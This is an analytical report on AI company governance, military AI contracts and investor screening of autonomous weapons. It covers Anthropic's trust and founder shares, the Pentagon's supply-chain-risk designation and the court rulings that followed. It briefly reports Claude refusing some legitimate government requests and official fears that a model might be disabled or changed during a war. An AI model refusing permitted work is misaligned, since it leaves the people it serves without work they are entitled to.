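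In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. They also extended Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models until 2032, including models built after AGI. A declaration would no longer have ended those rights, though it would still have ended Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue.

That remaining effect ended in April 2026. OpenAI (2026) says that under the new terms it will pay Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a fixed total. Microsoft keeps a licence through 2032, but it is no longer exclusive. The announcement doesn't mention the AGI clause by name, but The Decoder reports that the clause is gone.

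OpenAI and Microsoft both had good commercial reasons to drop the AGI clause, since neither could easily plan data centres or a share sale around an event nobody could define. The loss for safety is smaller than it might seem, because the clause determined only whether Microsoft could use AGI. It never required OpenAI to test AGI, delay it or share its benefits.

### What happened when OpenAI's board used its power

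On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board was within its rights, because it controlled the nonprofit that controlled the company, and the directors had no duty to increase investors' profits. Four of the six directors voted for the dismissal. Microsoft had no seat on the board and learned of the dismissal only shortly before the public did.

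The investors couldn't vote out OpenAI's directors, but they could apply pressure in other ways. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* recounts how Microsoft, venture capitalists and OpenAI's staff campaigned for Altman's return. The staff owned equity in a company worth more than $80 billion, and many were about to sell some of it. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him. Microsoft also had a licence to OpenAI's existing models. If those employees had left, the board would have kept legal control of OpenAI but lost most of its workforce.

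Altman returned after five days, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board. A law firm later reviewed the events for the new board and found that the old board had acted within its authority, but that it had dismissed Altman because of a breakdown of trust, not concerns about product safety or the pace of development.

The crisis is weak evidence about what would happen if directors tried to stop a dangerous model, because the board gave the staff very little explanation. They might have reacted differently to evidence that a model was about to escape, but they would still have lost a lot of money by siding with the board. A board's legal power to stop a company has little effect if everyone needed to run it can move to a competitor that won't stop.

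### Anthropic's public benefit status

Anthropic's investors and customers asked that weekend whether the same thing could happen there. Its general counsel, Brian Israel, told them it couldn't, according to TIME. No nonprofit controlled Anthropic. It was a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company's conduct affects. OpenAI's for-profit company took the same legal form in 2025.

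A company's legal form matters most when the profitable choice and the responsible choice differ. In Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Musk's purchase of Twitter. Musk's offer was so high that Twitter's directors would have breached their duty to shareholders by refusing it, even if they had thought he was the wrong owner. The directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed other considerations.

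Delaware law lets directors make such choices but does little to force them to. Only shareholders can sue over how the directors balanced the interests, and in a listed company they need shares worth $2 million, or 2% of the company if that is less. Someone injured by an AI system can't sue on this ground. A court will generally accept the directors' decision if they were well informed, had no conflict of interest and their decision wasn't absurd.

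Anthropic also largely decides how to measure its own success. Its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) assesses the company's progress under five headings, the first of which is solving the technical problems of AI safety. An annual report makes it easier to notice if the company quietly changes its goals, but readers can't use it to judge whether a safety measure that Anthropic chose not to take would have been worthwhile.

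### The trust and the founders' share

Anthropic's more unusual device is its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who choose some of the company's directors. Anthropic says it wanted directors to be accountable when the consequences of their decisions would "reach far beyond Anthropic". According to Vox, the trustees own no shares, and under the original plan they received "modest" pay and chose their own successors. The trust is a "purpose trust", which exists to achieve an aim rather than to benefit particular people, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). The trustees could at first choose one of five directors, and were to gain the right to choose a majority as time passed and the company raised more money.

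Before it listed in November 2026, Anthropic divided votes and profits among five kinds of shares. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out who holds each kind and what rights it carries.

| Shares | Holder | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share | Yes |
| Class N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
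| Class T, a single share | The trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors, with a restriction on one seat | No |
| Class F, a single share | A company that the seven founders own | 50.1% of votes on general shareholder matters | No |
| Class E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |

The founders decide by majority how to vote the Class F share, so any four of the seven can control it, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that each founder's ordinary shares carry another 1.6% of the total vote after the listing. If all seven agree, they therefore cast about 61% of the votes, enough to outvote all other shareholders combined.

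Boston 25 News reports that Anthropic's trustees choose three of the seven directors on their own, and shareholders, led by the founders, choose another three. The trustees nominate the seventh, but can't appoint or remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control. Before the listing, the trustees could elect four directors, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). They still nominally select a majority of the board, but can no longer do so without the founders' agreement.

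### Who would win an argument about slowing down

Suppose the trustees believe that Anthropic's next model is too dangerous to finish, but the founders want to continue. The trustees can't order a pause or dismiss the chief executive themselves. They can replace their three directors with people who favour a pause, but the three directors the founders elected will presumably vote against it, leaving the seventh director to decide. If that director sides with the trustees, the board can order the pause and dismiss a chief executive who refuses.

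Mowshowitz, after reading the filing for thezvi, concludes that the founders can still overrule the trust if the employees join them. Employees' votes on such matters depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity, so the voters are not quite the same group as the OpenAI staff who brought Altman back. But OpenAI's staff had to threaten to resign, whereas Anthropic's rules give employees a formal role in overruling the trustees. The trustees can therefore count on winning only if the seventh director agrees with them and the employees don't side with the founders.

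If the founders want to slow down and the trustees don't, the founders are in a much stronger position because they run the company and can stop training the model. To make them continue, the trustees would again need the seventh director, whom they can't replace without the founders' committee.

Outside shareholders could propose that Anthropic pause or go faster, but they would lose the vote. Protos reports that Anthropic tells buyers of Class A shares that they can't change the result "regardless of how they vote". A lawsuit to stop a pause is unlikely to help, because a public benefit corporation's directors are allowed to make a considered decision to pause.

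Business partners that have no votes may influence a company more than its voting shareholders do. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can make $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic depend on revenue targets. thezvi puts Anthropic's computing commitments, many of which it can't cancel, at roughly $800 billion, or $80 billion a year if spread evenly over ten years.

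Anthropic could still afford a short pause. It had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, and raised another $81 billion in its listing. Together, these would cover the $80 billion a year for more than two and a half years, even with no sales. It could also keep selling its existing models, which brought in $16.8 billion in the third quarter. A pause of several years would be much harder, especially if customers moved to rivals that had kept going.

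### Permission to slow down, or control without a duty

Supporters of these rules can reasonably argue that they let managers put safety ahead of profit. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that Anthropic warns in the filing that its structure may lead to decisions that conflict with shareholders' financial interests. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* adds that the company may delay or abandon business opportunities. Investors who bought shares after reading this were warned of the risk. The founders' share also prevents a hostile bidder or an impatient fund from replacing managers who have stopped a profitable project.

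The same share protects founders who want to race. Each founder kept about 240 million ordinary shares, worth around $20 billion at the offering price. They have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, which weakens the personal motive for profit, but their charities will still receive more if the shares rise. The share structure does not define how dangerous a model must be before the company has to stop. The Responsible Scaling Policy covers dangerous capabilities, but Anthropic can revise it.

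A determined trust could make up for some of this, but its record so far is not reassuring. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that directors appointed by the trust were a majority of the board. One of them resigned the next month, and loops found the seat still empty in October, when the chief executive could break a tied vote. The business ethicist Ewan Kingston noted that year that only three trustees remained and that they seemed to have less expertise in loss of control than in foreign policy and economics. One was Ben Bernanke, the former head of the Federal Reserve. The first trustees had included Christiano, who has worked on loss of control for years. In October the trust added Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*.

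Outsiders have also found it hard to establish when the trust's power ends. Vox wrote in 2023 that people hoped the trust's directors would act as a "kill switch" for dangerous AI. By June 2026 Fortune was using the same phrase for a power that a supermajority of investors held under the arrangement. Loops could not find this power in the company's charter and assumed it was in the trust agreement, which was not public.

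The founders' control is temporary, because the Class F share eventually expires and the trust will have the most control once enough founders have left. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the board will then split into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, which makes a takeover slower. Mowshowitz expects the founders' control to last until well after the date by which Anthropic expects AI to have transformed the world. If so, the trust would gain its full power after the decisions Anthropic designed it for.

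For now, the decision to slow down therefore rests mainly with seven people. As Mowshowitz reads the filing, they have indicated that Anthropic will give outside evaluators access whether or not other companies do, but will accept the rest of Amodei's plan for a slower pace only if the whole industry does.

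## How technology companies decide whether to supply autonomous weapons

Since 2014, some technology companies have put their principles ahead of their profits by refusing to arm military customers, and some have later changed their minds. Their managers have to judge how much revenue they would give up, how staff and customers would react, whether the product is reliable enough for decisions about killing, what the government might do to a company that refuses, and whether some uses are wrong regardless of the revenue.

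### How the sums work

Suppose a software company is offered a contract to supply target-recognition software for attack drones. The contract would bring in €50 million a year for four years, and the company keeps 30% of sales as profit, so it would earn €60 million. But if 100 engineers resign in protest and each costs €200,000 to replace, the company loses €20 million. If civilian customers who spend €40 million a year also leave, it loses another €48 million of profit over the four years. Accepting the contract would then cost the company €8 million overall.

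The government's reaction can reverse this result. Suppose the company also sells €300 million of ordinary software a year to public bodies, which earns it €360 million over the same period. If refusing carries a 10% chance of losing all of that business, the expected loss is €36 million. Accepting is cheaper whenever that chance is above about 2%.

At least in the United States, legal protections for military suppliers make claims from injured civilians less of a concern. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a military supplier is generally not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier disclosed any dangers it knew about that the government didn't. After an American warship shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people, a federal appeals court dismissed relatives'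 claims against both the government and the makers of the ship's combat system.

Reliability still affects the decision, because an army won't keep buying a weapon that kills its own soldiers. The legal protection may also be a poor fit for general AI models, since nobody writes precise specifications for how they will behave.

A company that sets a moral limit rules out uses it thinks are wrong before making any of these calculations. The amount of business it gives up depends on how it words the limit.

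### What companies promised

Clearpath Robotics, a Canadian maker of unmanned vehicles, is usually credited as the first company to refuse to build autonomous weapons. In August 2014 it promised not to build armed robots that act without a human in the loop, saying it was putting ethics ahead of possible future revenue. Clearpath had no such weapon on sale, so it gave up only contracts it might have won later, and it continued to work for military customers.

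Most of the commitments that followed were also cheap to make, and some of them bound nobody.

| Commitment | What signatories promised | What they could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Clearpath's statement, 2014 | Not to make armed robots that act without a human in the loop | Sell other robots to armed forces |
| Researchers' open letter, 2015 | Nothing, though they called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control | Anything |
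| Company founders' letter to the UN, 2017 | Nothing, though they asked states to prevent an arms race | Anything |
| Lethal autonomous weapons pledge, 2018 | Not to take part in or support the development, manufacture, trade or use of these weapons | Work on weapons that a person fires |
| Google's AI principles, 2018 | Not to develop AI for weapons whose main purpose is to injure people | Other military work, such as cybersecurity and training |
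| Robot makers' letter, 2022 | Not to arm their general-purpose robots or help others to do so | Sell unarmed robots to armies |

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, organised the 2015 letter and the 2018 pledge not to support autonomous weapons. Musk and DeepMind's Hassabis signed both. In 2017, 116 founders of robotics and AI companies, including Musk, wrote to the UN about autonomous weapons. More than 160 organisations, including Google DeepMind and Clearpath, signed the 2018 pledge when it was released. Nobody was responsible for checking whether they kept it. A signatory could also argue that selling target-recognition software to a drone maker didn't support an autonomous weapon, as long as a soldier approved each strike.

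The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to identify people and vehicles in drone footage, and Google supplied some of the AI under contract. The software helped human analysts and did not carry out attacks. Even so, more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter in 2018 saying that the company should not be in the business of war, and about a dozen resigned. That June, Google said it would not renew the contract, and it published its AI principles a few days later.

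Google had told staff that the contract was worth $9 million, while leaked emails suggested that it might grow to $250 million a year. Even the larger figure was less than 0.2% of its parent company's 2018 sales, so Google had much more to lose from a revolt by its engineers. After Google withdrew, Palantir, a data-analysis company, took over much of the work and now sells a product that grew out of it, the Maven Smart System. Its users include the US military and NATO, and Poland signed a five-year deal for it worth about $300 million on 27 November 2026, according to Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk*.

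Boston Dynamics and five other robot makers issued the 2022 letter after people had begun attaching guns to commercial robots. The signatories also promised to review customers' plans where possible, but a maker has little control over a robot once it has been resold. In 2024 Chinese state television showed soldiers training with a rifle-carrying robot dog that looked like a model from Unitree, one of the signatories. Unitree said it did not sell to the military.

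### Why companies changed their minds

In January 2024 OpenAI removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy but kept a rule against using its services to develop weapons or harm people. OpenAI said it wanted clearer rules, and that the old wording might have blocked national security work it supported, such as cybersecurity tools for the Pentagon's research agency. By December it had agreed to work with Anduril, an arms company, on systems for defending against drones.

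When Google dropped its weapons pledge in February 2025, Hassabis and another executive, James Manyika, wrote in a blog post that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. In place of the pledge, they promised human oversight and respect for international law. Their reason supports working with democratic governments, which Google's old principles already allowed. It supports dropping the weapons ban only if democracies would otherwise have to rely on worse weapons or less careful suppliers, and Google didn't show that they would.

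Military work had also become more commercially attractive. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, in which cheap drones became central to the fighting, made many people in the industry more willing to do such work. Staff also had less power to oppose it. Google largely gave protesters what they wanted in 2018, but in April 2024 it dismissed about 50 employees after protests over a cloud contract with Israel. In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon offered Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI agreements worth up to $200 million each.

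Musk's role as a Pentagon adviser shows how little the earlier signatures restrict anyone now. In September 2026 the Pentagon named him and Palmer Luckey, the founder of Anduril, among the leaders of an advisory panel on future military technology. Watchdog groups are suing over the panel's secrecy and possible conflicts of interest, according to IBTimes UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'* (2026). Advising on military technology doesn't in itself break the 2018 pledge, but the panel's work may well include autonomous weapons.

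### The two exceptions Anthropic wanted

Anthropic accepted military work within limits. US defence and intelligence agencies had used its Claude models since 2024. By January 2026, its terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but they had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these terms and could not see how the Pentagon used the model, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

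In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put a clause allowing this in every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but insisted on keeping these two.

Anthropic gave different reasons for its exceptions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values. He objected to fully autonomous weapons only on the grounds that today's models are "simply not reliable enough", and wrote that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense". Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon make them more reliable,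 but the Pentagon had not accepted. Anthropic could therefore drop the weapons exception once models improved, without contradicting itself.

The Pentagon's rules require it to test autonomous weapons before using them, so much of the disagreement was about who should decide when a model is good enough. Anthropic knows more about how its models fail, while the Pentagon knows more about the battlefield and answers to elected leaders. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may decline the government's business, but a critical supplier should not keep control over lawful military uses. One Pentagon official said Anthropic had suggested that officers would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. If so, officers might not have time to call during an attack. But a military that dislikes a supplier's terms can buy from another, and Amodei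 had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch.

The government had other suppliers. Musk's xAI had reportedly accepted the "all lawful uses" standard, and OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the government's break with Anthropic. Under the terms OpenAI published, its models won't independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. This is much weaker than Anthropic's exception, because Pentagon policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" without requiring a person to approve every attack, and the Pentagon can change that policy.

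OpenAI said it would also keep its own safety systems running. In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei called these systems "safety theater". OpenAI later amended the agreement to restrict domestic surveillance, though sceptics thought the wording vague enough to allow some, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69*. The newsletter also reports that OpenAI was working on voice control for drone swarms in a US military trial.

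### The designation and the two court cases

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would declare it a "supply chain risk", or might use the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei pointed out that these threats were contradictory, because the Pentagon would be calling Anthropic a danger to national security while treating Claude as essential to it.

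On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced the designation and said that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* that the law allowed restrictions only on contractors' Pentagon work, not on their other business.

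The Pentagon made the designation under two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in separate courts.

| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, on Pentagon procurement | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose actions create the risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
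| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |
| Effect | The court permanently blocked the designation | The designation remains in force |

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government's whole justification was a four-page memorandum, whose author warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. But Lin noted that Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has it, and by then the government had stopped claiming otherwise. Officials also hadn't behaved as if they feared sabotage. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, the memorandum's author emailed Amodei about the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

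In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the majority of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit reasoned that the Pentagon couldn't be sure Claude would work when needed, because Anthropic trains it before delivery to refuse certain tasks and it had refused some government requests. The best-documented refusals involved the government's disease-control agency, which was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic had worked with the government to fix the problem. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

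The two courts' rulings on the meaning of "supply chain risk" are compatible, because only the law in the California case requires an adversary, but their rulings on free speech conflict. Lin concluded that the government was punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and noted that officials first raised the designation after the dispute had reached the press. The Washington majority concluded that the government acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, since the Pentagon had tolerated the company's advocacy for years. The evidence for the two explanations is hard to separate because Amodei's public statement of 26 February both criticised the Pentagon's demand and refused it.

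The Washington ruling could affect companies that have nothing to do with weapons. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, warned that the government could now designate any contractor that enforces restrictions the government dislikes, even lawful ones. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* gives the example of a software provider that can cut off customers who don't pay, an ability that might be enough for designation under the majority's reading.

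Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and by 20 November the court had not decided. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the court to grant the rehearing because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are little evidence for a forecast, but the dissent probably improves Anthropic's chances.

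### What the refusal cost

Anthropic's Pentagon agreement was worth up to $200 million over two years, little more than one day's sales at the company's third-quarter 2026 rate. Government contracts brought in less than 1% of its revenue, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*. If the dispute had affected only those contracts, keeping the weapons exception would have cost Anthropic little revenue.

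Anthropic feared a much larger loss because other customers also depended on the government. It told the California court that the full set of restrictions could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", including 50–100% of what it earned from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients. More than 100 business customers contacted it with concerns about the designation. One partner with a contract worth several million dollars a year replaced Claude with a competitor's model for its work with the US drug regulator.

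The Washington court doubted that the designation had done much harm, noting that Anthropic's reported valuation had since risen above $900 billion. It had been $380 billion in February. But a company can grow quickly and still lose sales, and the California court had blocked most of the government's measures within a month. The rise in value is therefore weak evidence of what would have happened if every defence contractor had been forced to drop Anthropic.

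Publicity from the refusal may also have won Anthropic some business. The Center for AI Safety reported in March that more than a million people a day were signing up for Claude. Companies usually fear that their staff and investors will object to military work or to losing it. In this case, employees of two competitors, OpenAI and Google, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, as did a group of investors that included the Omidyar Network, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

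Anthropic still warned investors in its prospectus of "material revenue losses or business disruptions" from the dispute. Mint reports that the company also described how the Commerce Department restricted exports of two of Anthropic's newest models in June. Anthropic had to disable them for all customers until the government lifted the restrictions. The company warned that such actions could damage its reputation with customers, partners, employees and investors, whatever the final outcome.

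Contractors cannot use Claude on Pentagon contracts that carry the ban, but it is unclear whether this covers software such as a company-wide accounting program that runs on Claude. National Law Review predicts that some contractors will remove Anthropic's products entirely rather than risk a violation. A supplier can therefore lose civilian business even when a ban formally applies only to military work. Other AI companies now have good reason to expect retaliation if they refuse.

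### The arguments over building them

Founders of defence-technology companies mostly argue that their weapons deter war. Palmer Luckey of Anduril and Alex Karp of Palantir say that a democracy with better weapons is less likely to have to fight. Autonomy matters to this argument because an enemy can jam the radio link to a remotely piloted drone, while a drone that finds its own target can keep operating without the link. With thousands of such drones, a small country might deter an invasion by threatening heavy losses.

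Opponents answer that the invader can buy the same drones, and that each side's advantage lasts only until the other catches up. The deterrence argument also fits some weapons better than others. A system that attacks only warships and incoming missiles could help deter an invasion without having to distinguish soldiers from civilians.

Supporters also argue that machines could be more precise. The roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that robots can hold fire when a soldier might shoot out of fear or revenge. Luckey often compares autonomous weapons with landmines, which can't tell a school bus from a tank. That is a low standard, since most countries have banned anti-personnel mines. A fairer comparison is with a trained soldier or pilot, but it requires test data that armies rarely publish.

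Even a very accurate system can make many mistakes when it scans many people. Suppose drones scan 20,000 people a day, of whom 50 are enemy fighters. The software recognises 95% of the fighters and mistakes one civilian in 1,000 for a fighter. It will correctly select about 48 fighters but also about 20 civilians, so nearly 30% of its targets will be civilians. A human checker could catch some of these errors, though probably not many with only a few seconds for each decision. Without a checker, one software flaw could affect every drone that uses it on the same day, whereas soldiers' mistakes are usually more independent of each other.

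It is also unclear who would be responsible for deaths caused by an autonomous weapon. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that the programmer may have given fair warning of the system's limits, the commander may have been unable to predict what it would do, and nobody can punish a machine. The usual reply is that commanders are responsible for the weapons they choose to use, so a commander who uses an unpredictable one has done something wrong. This reply is convincing for reckless commanders but less so for a careful one whose weapon passed its tests. In the United States, suing the manufacturer is unlikely to solve the problem because suppliers have legal protection.

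The speed of autonomous weapons creates a danger of escalation. In May 2010 automated trading helped send American share prices down by about 9% within minutes before they mostly recovered. Stock exchanges can halt trading, but two hostile armies have no shared authority that can stop their machines. Supporters reply that losing a machine gives a government less reason to retaliate than losing a pilot, and there is some evidence for this. When Iran shot down an American drone in 2019, Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. But if losses are easier to accept, governments may take more risks.

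The 2015 letter's signatories worried most about proliferation. Unlike nuclear weapons, they wrote, autonomous weapons need no rare materials, so they would become cheap and reach terrorists and dictators. Simple drones are spreading anyway, because armies and armed groups already build them from commercial parts. Reliable target recognition is harder to develop, but once developed, it can be stolen and copied at almost no cost. A company that builds it therefore has to count theft among the contract's risks.

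The founders most often argue that if they refuse, a rival will do the work. Project Maven supports this argument, since Palantir carried on after Google left. The argument is weaker when few companies can supply the product. Hegseth told Anthropic that Claude had "exquisite capabilities", and the government allowed up to six months to replace it, so a refusal by one of the best suppliers can at least cause a delay. A refusal by all of them would matter much more, but no company can arrange that alone. Governments sometimes can, as in 1995, when they agreed to ban lasers designed to blind people before any army had used them widely.

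Defence founders disagree about whether to remove people from the decision to use lethal force. Brandon Tseng, a co-founder of the drone company Shield AI, said in 2024 that nobody in Congress wanted fully autonomous weapons, though Luckey and others were more open to them. The German company Helsing, which makes attack drones, says a human should remain in control of decisions to use lethal force. A company that makes this promise must still decide what its drones do when the enemy jams their link to the human operator.

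## How investors screen out or finance autonomous weapons

Investors can refuse to finance companies that build autonomous weapons, usually through an exclusion, which is a rule against holding companies that do a named activity. Many funds exclude makers of "controversial weapons", the investment industry's category for weapons it considers indiscriminate or inhumane, usually because a treaty bans them. The category rarely includes autonomous weapons, because an exclusion depends on agreed definitions and public information that don't yet exist for them.

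### From a treaty to a sale

Local Pensions Partnership Investments (LPPI) manages money for British local-government pension funds. Its *Responsible Investment Policy Annex on Controversial Weapons* (2026) is based on five treaties that Britain has ratified. Four ban cluster munitions, anti-personnel mines, biological weapons and chemical weapons. The fifth, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, limits nuclear weapons to the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. LPPI therefore excludes companies that make nuclear weapons for other countries, such as India, but not companies that make them for Britain or the United States.

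Treaties bind states, so LPPI needs its own test for companies. It excludes a company that produces the weapon itself, or a core component that is "tailor-made and essential" for the weapon's lethal use. This excludes a company that makes fuses for cluster bombs, but not one that sells ordinary steel to the bomb factory. The test also allows companies that only maintain, integrate or test the weapons, and companies whose parent or subsidiary is the producer.

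Many funds exclude a company only if the activity brings in more than, say, 5% or 10% of its sales. LPPI sets no such minimum for controversial weapons, so its exclusion list includes Larsen & Toubro, a large Indian engineering group that earns most of its money from other work.

LPPI uses company reports and campaign groups' research to identify the companies it excludes, and updates its list every quarter. Many other investors buy a list from a data provider. LPPI's June 2026 list has 12 companies, all from Brazil, China, India or South Korea. Ten are listed at least partly because of cluster munitions. LPPI automatically screens its listed shares and bonds against the list. If it finds that it has invested in an excluded company, it sells, although it may wait for a private fund to end if leaving early would cost too much. When LPPI published the policy, a review had found no confirmed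 producer among its investments.

An autonomous weapon causes trouble at every step.

| Step | A maker of cluster munitions | A maker of drones that can choose their own targets |
|---|---|---|
| Norm | A 2008 convention bans the weapon | No treaty deals specifically with the weapon |
| Definition | A munition that scatters smaller explosives | Depends on what a human decides during an attack |
| Company test | The parts have no other use | The chips, cameras and AI models also have civilian uses |
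| List | Researchers can identify the product from catalogues and remains | Researchers need to know how an army configures the product |
| Sale | The fund sells its shares | The fund has no instruction to sell |

### Why autonomous weapons stay off the lists

The lack of a treaty on autonomous weapons matters most to funds like LPPI, which rely on treaties. LPPI's policy says that it may need to supplement these treaties with other laws or standards because of new technologies, but it hasn't done so for autonomous weapons.

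A fund can exclude weapons that no treaty bans. The University of Edinburgh uses a definition of controversial weapons from the data provider Sustainalytics that includes white phosphorus and depleted uranium, which no treaty bans outright. In 2024 the university set up a working group to review the definition. According to the university's *Summary of the Report from Short Life Working Group*, the group met four times in three weeks and considered whether to keep the definition, add lethal autonomous weapons and AI-directed targeting of people to it, or sell all investments in arms companies.

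The group rejected the first option and preferred the second. Members generally agreed about autonomous weapons but not about AI targeting, because they couldn't easily say which systems a ban would cover. It might cover software that proposes targets to an officer, like the Israeli programs used in Gaza, but it might also cover a mapping program the officer consults. The group concluded that the university needed clearer definitions before it could apply either category. It also suggested starting with the university's direct holdings, because pooled funds, which invest for many clients at once, are harder to change.

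Even under a good definition, a product's classification might not stay the same. A drone that needs its operator's approval for every strike can later choose targets without it, after a software update or because an enemy has jammed its radio. The manufacturer may also sell the same drone to one army that always keeps a human in control and to another that never does. A list provider can't see from outside how an army uses the drone, and the army has good reasons to keep that secret.

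The usual company tests also let the biggest suppliers through. Suppose a cloud company with €200 billion in yearly sales earns €2 billion from software that helps drones find targets, while a small company earns all of its €50 million from such software. A 5% revenue test excludes the small company but not the cloud company, which sells 40 times as much of the software. LPPI's component test has no revenue threshold, but the cloud company would probably pass it too, because a general AI model isn't "tailor-made" for a weapon. Another company that installs the model in the drone could argue that it does integration rather than production.

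The Dutch peace organisation PAX studies individual companies involved in controversial weapons and campaigns for investors to put pressure on them or sell their shares in them. Its 2019 report *Don't Be Evil?* used public information and a questionnaire to examine 50 technology companies in 12 countries. PAX assessed whether each company was developing technology relevant to lethal autonomous weapons, worked on relevant military projects, and had promised not to contribute to such weapons. It rated 21 companies as high concern, including Amazon and Microsoft, 22 as medium concern and seven as best practice. A second PAX survey that year, *Slippery Slope*, examined 50 arms producers and rated 30 as high concern.

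These ratings combine a company's ability, activity and promises, so a "high concern" company wasn't necessarily building an autonomous weapon. They also go out of date quickly. PAX put Google in the best group in 2019, largely because of the weapons pledge that Google dropped in 2025. But the method does identify general technology companies, which a revenue test would miss.

### Norway's oil fund

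Norway's Government Pension Fund Global came closer than any other investor to formally excluding autonomous weapons. The fund is worth about $2.3 trillion and owns around 1.5% of the world's listed shares. Other investors often copy its weapons rules. An independent Council on Ethics examines companies, and until November 2025 it could recommend that Norges Bank, the central bank that manages the fund, exclude them.

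In June 2020 a committee under the law professor Ola Mestad proposed adding lethal autonomous weapons to the fund's list of forbidden weapons. According to the Norwegian government's English summary, *Values and Responsibility* (2020), the rule would have covered companies that develop or produce such weapons or their key components. The committee thought future machines might learn to tell soldiers from civilians, but still objected to them because nobody could properly be held accountable for their decisions. Unlike Amodei's complaint about reliability, this objection would still apply if the software improved.

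The Norwegian government declined to adopt the exclusion in April 2021. The Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *Strengthening of the ethical framework for the Government Pension Fund Global* (2021) agrees that the weapons are "fundamentally problematic" in some respects, but gives two reasons to wait: there was no clear definition, and according to the committee nobody had yet used such a weapon. The second reason is now weaker. *Stop Killer Robots*, by Etica Funds, an Italian asset manager that avoids all arms companies, cites experts who had counted about 200 autonomous weapon systems deployed in Ukraine, the Middle East and Africa. There was still no clear definition when the ministry later explained the decision to parliament. A majority of parliament's finance committee had said it expected an exclusion once there was a precise enough definition.

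Norway adopted a rule against companies that sell weapons to states that use them in serious and systematic violations of the laws of war. This rule could cover a maker of autonomous weapons without defining autonomy, because it depends on how the buyer uses the weapons. But it would apply only after the violations had occurred, and it would not cover a company whose buyers comply with the laws of war.

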